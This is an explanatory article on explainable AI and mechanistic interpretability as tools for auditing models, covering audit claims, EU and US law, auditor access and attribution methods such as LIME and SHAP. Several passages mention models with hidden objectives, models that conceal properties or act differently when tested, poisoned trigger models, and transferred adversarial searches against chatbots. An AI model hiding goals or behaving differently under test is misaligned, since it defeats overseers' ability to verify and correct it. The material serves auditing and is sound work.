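# Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability as ways to audit deep models

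## What explainable AI promised, and how mechanistic interpretability relates to it

Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them, check them or are affected by them. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained network by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. An auditor, who checks a stated claim about a system and reports what the evidence supports, might use either. The two fields grew up largely apart, and researchers still disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability is a branch of XAI.

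### Why reading the code is not enough

Most of the systems at issue are deep networks, which calculate their output in many layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a loan applicant's income and debts. A unit in the first layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In one common design, the function turns negative sums into zero, so a neuron with two inputs computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. They are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer's numbers are the output, such as a probability that the applicant will repay.

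Programmers write a deep model's layer structure and training procedure, but training sets the weights. It starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them over many examples to reduce the error. Someone who reads the code of a loan model can therefore learn how many layers it has and the order of the multiplications, but won't find a line that refuses people whose debts exceed half their income. If the model refuses such people, that is the combined effect of thousands or billions of weights. Seeing every weight would not help much either, because the role of each number would still be unclear.

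Early AI programs were easier to explain because they mostly performed logical inference and could print a trace of their steps. Even so, Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that users did not find a summary of a program's inner workings to be a satisfactory explanation.

### Four promises

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up an explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm et al., 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The agency wanted systems that could explain their rationale to users, show their strengths and weaknesses, and let users predict their future behaviour. The users Gunning and Aha had in mind were analysts sifting intelligence and operators sending vehicles on missions. Their account barely mentions the people affected by a system's decisions.

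Lipton (2016) concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretable" had no agreed technical meaning and that papers used it for several different things. Their common motivation was a concern that accuracy on test data leaves something out. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk, and measuring accuracy on the same records would not have revealed the problem.

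Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. For example, nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, or write down every form of unfairness in advance. Uncertainty alone does not create the need, because engineers can often measure it. They also note that some systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, work without explanations.

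Four separate promises run through this literature, and an explanation that keeps one of them may do nothing for the others.

XAI promised people a reason for the decisions that affect them. Lipton, writing as the European Union was preparing rules on automated decisions, said that a useful reason must rest on falsifiable claims, and that the person must have some way to challenge those claims and get the decision changed. Lipton added that little of the published work addressed this.

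Explainable AI promised developers a debugging aid. Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe work on image classifiers that an attacker has poisoned so that a hidden trigger causes errors. A person with an explanation tool found and characterised the poisoned models better than the automated systems of September 2020 did alone. Developers can tolerate a rough explanation because they can try a fix and see whether it works.

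A regulator wants to check that a system complies with a rule. The slides refer to defensible decision *patterns*, so the regulator needs to look at more than one decision. A sound reason for refusing one loan is little evidence that the next thousand refusals are sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local explanation, which covers one decision, from global explanation, which covers the model's general tendencies, and they suggest that anyone looking for bias may need the global kind.

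Of the promises of explainable AI, grounds for trust is the hardest to define. Lipton pointed out that if trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. DARPA asked for "appropriate" trust, which includes knowing when to doubt. Its user studies had about 12,700 participants. According to Turek's summary, people preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. A user's approval of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it helps. Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended stricter tests. Ideally, experts would do their real task with and without the explanation. In a less expensive test, lay people would try to predict the model's output from the explanation. They accepted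 formal proxies, such as how few terms a model has, mainly where human studies had already validated them.

### Models that people can read

One way to keep the promises of explainable AI is to build models that need no separate explanation. Lipton distinguished three senses in which a model might be transparent. *Simulatability* means that a person could work through every step from the input and the weights to the prediction in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, settles on a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

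A later survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats these senses as nested, so that any model a person can simulate also counts as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's own remarks fit that scheme badly, since a very small neural network might be easier to work through by hand than a huge decision tree, but its training would come with no guarantee. Simple models can also be misread. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has data on old age or weak immunity, so a reader who can see the weight could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

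The alternative is post hoc explanation, which is applied after training to a model that was not designed to be readable and does not reduce the model's accuracy. Lipton warned that people can tune such explanations, deliberately or not, until they are plausible but misleading, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to hide discrimination.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejected post hoc explanation for such decisions. Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or is secret because a company owns it. Rudin argues that an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. But an explanation that agrees with the model in only 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell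 which cases those are.

A second model built to explain the first can match its outputs and still misdescribe how they arise. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only the other two. Rudin wrote that it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. This undercuts ProPublica's claim about how the score is produced, though it does not show that the score is fair. The linear model may lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output.

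Explanations can also contain too little information to be useful. Rudin shows two essentially identical heat maps of the image regions a classifier relied on, one as evidence that the picture shows a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

Readable models can predict about as well as more complex ones, although the usual objection to them is that they are less accurate. Rudin gives the example of a model with three if-then rules, using only age and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. DARPA's announcement of its programme included a chart showing readable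 models as less accurate, but Rudin objected that it had no units on its axes and no data behind it, and Gunning and Aha themselves call their version "notional".

This is strong evidence for problems whose data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as bail, credit and much of medicine. An auditor of such a system can reasonably start by asking why it is opaque. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, where readability is harder to define.

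### A branch of explainable AI, or a different project

Rudin's dilemma concerns a second model that imitates the first. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the first model directly, from its weights and activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand, and repeats others' comparison of it to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The work began with image models, and its early results appeared largely on blogs and forums. When its practitioners turned to language models, another community was already interpreting those models by other means, and some of its members complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods.

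Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as a type of XAI, a post hoc approach that works on one model at a time. The argument for treating it as a different project is based on its goal.

Kästner and Crook make that case most fully in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They say that XAI as usually practised follows a "divide-and-conquer strategy" that matches a particular method to a particular audience and question. The method may correctly identify which parts of the input mattered for one decision, but no number of these results explains how the system works as a whole. Without that explanation, nobody can predict how the system will behave in untested situations. Safety depends on those situations because there are far too many possible inputs to test.

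Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. A method that highlighted the label as important would have been correct, but it would not have explained why the label changed the classification. Researchers found the explanation inside the network, in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this made the error easy to understand and predict.

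Kästner and Crook's longer example comes from Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. The team found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back, layer by layer, to the input. They also tested the neurons on natural and artificial images to rule out that they were detecting particular curved objects rather than curves. The procedure they found can be described in a few sentences, though more than 50,000 weights carry it out. One of the team followed this description to set the weights of a blank network by hand, and that network responded to images much as the original did. Matching behaviour alone would be open to Rudin's point about COMPAS, but it counts for more here because the team derived their account from the actual connections.

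Still, this covers only one ability in the early layers of one network, not a whole system. In reply to doubts about scale, Kästner and Crook give two reasons to attempt larger analyses. They argue that researchers look for recurring patterns and so need not examine every weight, and that findings from one model may carry over to similar ones. They also concede that the work is expensive and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and they regard the two approaches as complementary.

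Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats mechanistic interpretability as one approach within XAI and bases it on a theory from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts that produce something, what each part does, and how their organisation yields the result. Scientists break the behaviour into sub-tasks (decomposition), assign each sub-task to a part (localization) and sometimes rebuild the whole (recomposition), as the curve team did. Rabiza argues that the explanation can be a sketch that leaves out the hardware, which rarely matters to whether a decision was right. This is a reply to the possible objection that mechanisms must be physical, while a network is a piece of mathematics.

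Rabiza also concedes that a mechanistic account may mean nothing to a lay person, even though it makes a model easier for specialists to study. Rabiza hopes that simplified, higher-level versions will serve the public, but says that more studies with actual users are needed to find out. For now, mechanistic work mainly serves developers and technically expert regulators, and offers little to an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

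The field's basic vocabulary is also unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), which likewise places the field within XAI, singles out the word "feature". Researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a pattern of activations, and for the thing in the world that this represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The older XAI literature also uses the word for a piece of the input, such as income. It is safer to say "input feature" for the piece of input and "internal feature" for the direction or pattern in the activations.

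Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. The same network yields a few broad internal features or many narrow ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend judging each way of dividing the network by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. That seems right for research, but it makes some claims hard to audit. For example, the claim "The model has no internal feature for ethnicity" is not definite until someone specifies which division it refers to, what would count as representing ethnicity, and whether the network must also use the feature for it to matter.

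### What makes something an audit

An audit needs a claim about a system, a standard for judging that claim, evidence, and an auditor independent enough to report unwelcome findings. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter about the standard, requiring criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain.

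Writers disagree about how independent an auditor must be. *AI auditing* accepts a team inside the company, provided it is separate from the engineers who built the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be outsiders, because companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. They also want these auditors to see confidential material, including model internals. Such access is far from common. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes AI audits as typically done from outside the company, without its cooperation.

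An audit of that kind can succeed without explaining anything. Metaxa's group asked chatbots thousands of questions about abortion law in the United States and compared the answers with a dataset of each state's actual law. Average accuracy was about 78%, but it ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota, and it was lower where the law was more restrictive. The audit measured accuracy against a clear standard, but it did not establish why the chatbots fail where they do. The curve-detector study, by contrast, explains part of a network in detail but does not assess whether the network is fit for any use.

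Many exercises called audits lack some of the parts of an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no independent external auditor and that fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

Explanations serve as evidence in an audit, and their value depends on the claim being audited. Suppose a lender states that its model ignores ethnicity. A list of the input features behind one refusal, with income and debt at the top, supports that claim only if the list is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and only for that applicant. It doesn't show whether the model infers ethnicity from a postcode in other cases.

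## Stating the claim and securing the access it needs

A lender's statement that its model ignores ethnicity is too vague to audit. It may mean only that the data have no column for ethnicity, that the model does not infer ethnicity from other data, or that the model does infer it but its decisions do not depend on it. The auditor first has to turn the statement into an audit claim, the exact statement that the audit will try to confirm or refute.

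Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose a useful form for such claims: the model reliably does a certain thing in a certain context, and an outside checker can decide whether it did so on test cases the checker controls. Their example is a model that refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. "The model is safe" does not fit, because no test case would settle it. The lender could revise its statement to claim that replacing only an applicant's name and postcode with ones typical of another ethnic group changes the decision in fewer than one application in a thousand. An auditor can test that, and the lender cannot easily reinterpret it afterwards.

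### Five kinds of claim

Some claims concern a single decision. A bank might say that it refused an applicant a loan because her debts exceeded 45% of her income. If the auditor changes only her debts, lowering them below that limit, and the model still refuses her, then lower debts alone would not have got her the loan. This doesn't show that debt played no part, since her income might have been low enough for a refusal on its own. So the bank needs to say whether it means that lower debts would have got her the loan, or only that her debts counted against her.

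A claim about dependence states that the model does, or does not, use a given factor across many decisions. One pair of applications that differ only in that factor and get different decisions refutes the claim that the model ignores it. The claim that the model relies on the factor fails if changing it makes no difference in the cases where it should matter. Changing only one factor is difficult because ethnicity, for example, is correlated with name, postcode and schooling, and the auditor has to decide which of these to change along with it.

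Claims about representation concern what information a model holds in its activations. Researchers usually test them with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Without access to the activations, the auditor can only question the chatbot and look for pandering in its answers. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats the two alike.

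A probe that works on new examples refutes the claim that the model does not represent the user's politics, but a failed probe supports the claim only weakly, because a better one might succeed. A capable chatbot will almost certainly represent what users have just said about themselves, so the probe will usually work, and the auditor will still have to find out whether the information affects the answers. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list mistaking correlation for causation as the typical pitfall of probing and advise following a probe with an experiment that changes the model's internals.

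Other claims describe the steps by which a model computes its answer. For example, a loan model might first estimate an applicant's spare income and then compare it with the repayments. This claim fails if researchers alter the internal value said to represent spare income and the decision does not change as predicted. Such claims are easy to state too loosely. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods made the results impossible to compare. Even the choice of measure can change which parts of a network look important, so a claim about steps should specify the inputs, the intervention and the measure.

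Finally, a developer may claim that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, a goal the model pursues without revealing it. One clear example refutes the claim, but no finite number of tests that find nothing can confirm it without further assumptions. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that conceals the property during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. Researchers dispute whether evidence from inside the model can better support such a claim, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists verifying the absence of specific harmful mechanisms as an unanswered question.

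Many worthwhile claims can be tested without explaining the model. The audit of chatbots' answers on abortion law, for example, needed only questions and answers to measure accuracy. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests, which look only at outputs, can also establish that a model has a given capability or that its bias stays within a stated limit.

### Legal duties to explain and to test

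European law comes closest to requiring explanations outright. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a genuine right to an explanation.

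The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it gave her indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she needed at least the personal data used, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

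The Court of Justice requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and in plain language, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The company may be able to meet it by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The ruling therefore concerns claims about why one decision was made. The words "actually applied" also seem to make faithfulness part of the legal standard, since a plausible explanation that does not match the scoring would not describe what the company did. CK herself may be unable to tell whether an explanation matches the scoring. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person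 may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access in such cases, and the Court held that EU law does not allow it. An authority can therefore get the material it needs to check the explanation the person receives.

The EU's AI Act contains a further right to an explanation. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers significant decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human made the final decision. The person affected can ask what role the system played and for "the main elements of the decision taken", unless other EU law already provides the right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, but the article requires only that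 it be "clear and meaningful". The deployer must provide the explanation, but may have bought the model from another company without ever seeing its weights.

The Act's duties on the builders of high-risk systems are looser about explanation. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. These figures are relevant to claims about which factors a model depends on, but a model can perform worse for one group without using group membership as a factor. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires builders to enable human overseers to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the tools available. In effect, this concerns claims about individual decisions, but Seth and Sankarapu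 observe that the article sets no threshold for correctness and no method of checking it. On a permissive reading, even an unfaithful heat map would satisfy the article.

Neither article applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU legislation in Annex I. The duties apply to Annex III systems that were on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay may not apply to Article 86, which is in a separate chapter of the Act. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's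 *Article 86* page gave its start date as 2 August 2026.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category the Act ties to high-impact capabilities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider that wants to show it has done this well may claim that some danger is absent, but the article does not require proof of absence.

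In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to send an adverse-action notice with the specific reasons or an offer to supply them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The stated reasons are also a claim about one decision, though the lender need not tell applicants what would have changed the outcome.

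California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, bears on absence claims indirectly, much as Article 55 does. According to Seth and Sankarapu, developers must produce a transparency report on how they assessed catastrophic risks and must report critical incidents within 15 days. The law does not require the third-party safety determination proposed in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

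None of these laws directly requires disclosure of which concepts a model represents. Only the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling mentions a full account of a model's steps, which it describes as too long and technical to count as an explanation. Claims about either are therefore more likely to serve as supporting evidence in an audit, for instance when a regulator doubts the reasons a company has given.

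### How much the auditor can see

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The claims in the right-hand column follow from the methods that each kind allows.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Claims the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (queries) | The system's outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Single decisions and dependence, on the inputs tried. One bad output can refute an absence claim. |
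| Grey-box (partial internals) | Queries plus some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Single decisions and dependence, and representation if the activations are included |
| White-box (full internals) | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Representation and steps, with a wider search for evidence against an absence claim |
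| Outside-the-box (documentation) | Code, training data, records of development and deployment, the developer's own test results | Mainly claims about how the developer built and tested the system. It also helps the auditor choose tests and trace faults. |

Auditors who can only query a model have to guess which inputs might cause trouble. Gradients reduce the guesswork by showing how the output would shift if each number inside the calculation changed slightly, which lets a program search for an input that makes the model fail. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an openly available model and then trying the result on the closed ones.

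Auditors also cannot learn from queries alone how a system is put together. When a chatbot declines a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A dangerous ability that the developer trained the model not to show may return after further training on a few examples, and an auditor can discover this only by doing that training. Documentation also helps. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

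*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for the more modest option, black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that querying works on any type of model and carries less risk for the developer. It also describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This is partly right, because an output is what the model did, whereas an explanation can misdescribe the model. But the guarantee covers only the inputs tested, and it assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it does under test, which is false if the model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour.

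These papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more than queries. That depends largely on the kind of claim being checked. If the claim is that a higher income would have won an applicant the contract, an auditor can change the income and run the model again. The auditor needs access to the model's activations, however, to check a claim that it holds no information about ethnicity.

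Developers worry that wider access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards drawn from software and other industries. Auditors could write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Under what the paper calls de facto white-box access, they could run any analysis on the developer's servers but not copy the weights. They could also work on the developer's premises, bound by confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed a remote interface that is both secure and flexible enough for rigorous auditing.

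As of January 2024, the known outside audits of leading proprietary models had used queries and limited documentation. Access has since widened a little. Seth and Sankarapu report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gets partial access to the internals of some of them through voluntary agreements with developers.

### Rules that assume more than auditors can check

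Seth and Sankarapu tried to show how the access that AI rules assume differs from the access that auditors have. They listed 21 "instruments" (laws, standards and voluntary frameworks), four of which, including the vetoed SB 1047, were there for comparison. For each instrument they recorded what it explicitly requires, what must be true of a model for that requirement to make sense, what evidence it accepts, and what access is needed to get that evidence.

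They then compared the assumed access, A, with the access that outside evaluators routinely obtain, V. They rated an instrument green if V was at least as high as A, amber if V fell short but controlled access to the model's internals could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that independent auditors do not yet have at scale. Their full table has three red entries, 16 amber, one on the border of green and amber, and one, a United Nations resolution, with no colour. The red entries are SB 53, SB 1047, and a group of AI Act provisions that includes Article 14. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, did best because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness.

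These colours rest heavily on judgement, as Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text. The colours also depend on more than the access levels. SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act have the same access code (queries plus documentation), but the Korean law is amber and SB 53 is red. Seth and Sankarapu chose red because they think a meaningful risk report would have to establish, among other things, that a model has no hidden objectives. They accept that a developer can comply with SB 53 without establishing this.

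Their scale is also partly their own, although they credit its five ascending levels to Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues do not include the highest level, verification by the state, and they treat documentation as a separate kind of access, not as a level between queries and partial internals. Both authors also work at Lexsi Labs, a company in the field, and they recommend more use of mechanistic evidence.

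Seth and Sankarapu tested how much their choices mattered. When they moved the five most debatable amber entries to green for the claims that ordinary tests can handle, 17 of the 21 still fell short on at least one kind of claim. This support is limited because the result still depends on reading demands about hidden objectives into the instruments. They also concede that many of the rules may deliberately ask for a documented process, as regulators in other fields do when full verification isn't possible. That reading fits the wording of Article 55 well. Their narrower warning still holds that a company can follow every required process and not know whether its model has a hidden objective.

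They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports one specific claim, such as the refusal to help with biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt is one the model should refuse
- an activation-patching result, which comes from copying activations between runs of the model to find the parts that the refusal depends on
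- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training and was not there before.

An outside checker would reproduce the evidence in a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret, and would publish the result even if the attempt failed. The checker or another independent body would set minimum standards, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. At that level, given one random prompt that calls for refusal and one that doesn't, the probe gives the first a higher score at least 95% of the time. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small-scale patching are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For models above about 405 billion, they call full patching in a sealed environment "aspirational".

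The trial could make a claim about refusals considerably more convincing. It seems less able to support claims that something is absent from a model, which motivate the paper. A checker can test refusals by collecting requests for help with weapons, but has no way to collect test cases for an objective that nobody has identified.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals and divides the work between different people. Experts in a field such as medicine define the safety property. Technical auditors locate and validate the relevant circuits, which are sets of connected internal parts said to carry out one behaviour. The explanation must then be put into the experts' terms, with an estimate of how much it covers. If the developer corrects a fault, auditors check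 whether the correction lasts and what side effects it has.

According to the paper, current methods fail on two of the eight requirements: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully into the experts' concepts with measured coverage. Coverage matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to approve a model. For example, auditors might tell a hospital that its diagnostic model recognises pneumonia by the texture of the lungs. If that accounts for 60% of the model's diagnoses, the other 40% may depend on something as irrelevant as which scanner took the picture.

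## Explaining a single decision with feature attribution

When a bank says it refused an applicant because of her debts, it makes a claim about one decision. The best-known explainable AI methods address such claims through feature attribution, which scores each input feature, such as income or debt, for its part in one output. The methods produce similar-looking charts but calculate different things, so an auditor who doesn't know what a score measures can easily read too much into it.

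### Gradients and integrated gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early method for image classifiers, the saliency map, which uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "husky", a program calculates, for each pixel, how much the husky score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. It then shades the pixels by the size of that effect to produce a heat map. A clear map may not reflect the model, since some methods produce a similar map even after researchers scramble the network's weights.

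The gradient can also be zero for an input that strongly affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, if a loan score stopped rising above a certain income, a well-paid applicant's income would get an attribution of zero.

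Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model, x the input and x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The method averages the gradient for input feature i along a straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change between the two. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in the output. The attributions for all the input features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, programs estimate the average by sampling the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line.

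Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved corrected versions of the claims, each with its own set of assumptions. The claim that the method is unique therefore depends on accepting one of those sets.

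### LIME

Integrated gradients needs access to the model's gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only to query the model. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case.

Suppose a classifier has labelled a message as being about atheism. LIME makes perhaps 5,000 copies of the message with random words missing and gets the classifier's output f(z) for each copy z. Copies that resemble the original x count for more, according to the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls. LIME then looks for a linear model g, using only a few words, that makes the weighted error

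Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

as small as it can. Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the copy still contains. The weights in g are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on test data. In the message they examined, the classifier based its prediction on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

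LIME can explain a decision only in terms of the features it is given. For images, it greys out patches. A sepia tone is not in any one patch, so LIME cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". No linear fit will be faithful if the model's output curves sharply even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g matches the model on the sampled copies and showing the user the result. An auditor could reasonably insist on seeing this measurement.

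### Shapley values and a loan score

LIME's weighting is a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which takes its rule from game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint profit among the members of a team according to what each one adds. In SHAP the team members are the inputs and the profit is the model's output:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

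The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. There are n inputs, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in output when i joins S. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an equivalent definition, in which the inputs are added in random order and each input's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added.

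Take a loan model with two inputs.

| Inputs known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Income only | 60 |
| Debt only | 40 |
| Both | 30 |

If income comes first, it raises the score from 50 to 60, and debt then lowers it by 30. If debt comes first, it lowers the score from 50 to 40, and income then lowers it by another 10. Income's two contributions are +10 and −10, so its Shapley value is 0. Debt's are −30 and −10, so its value is −20. Together they account for the fall from 50 to 30.

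Income changes the score in either order but still gets an attribution of zero. A model might behave like this if it treats a high income as a good sign in general but as a sign of overspending in someone with heavy debts. An auditor who concluded from the zero that the model ignores income would be wrong. If the input were postcode, the same arithmetic could help a lender present a model that uses postcode as one that ignores it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes cases in which SHAP gives no importance to relevant inputs, and others in which it gives importance to irrelevant ones.

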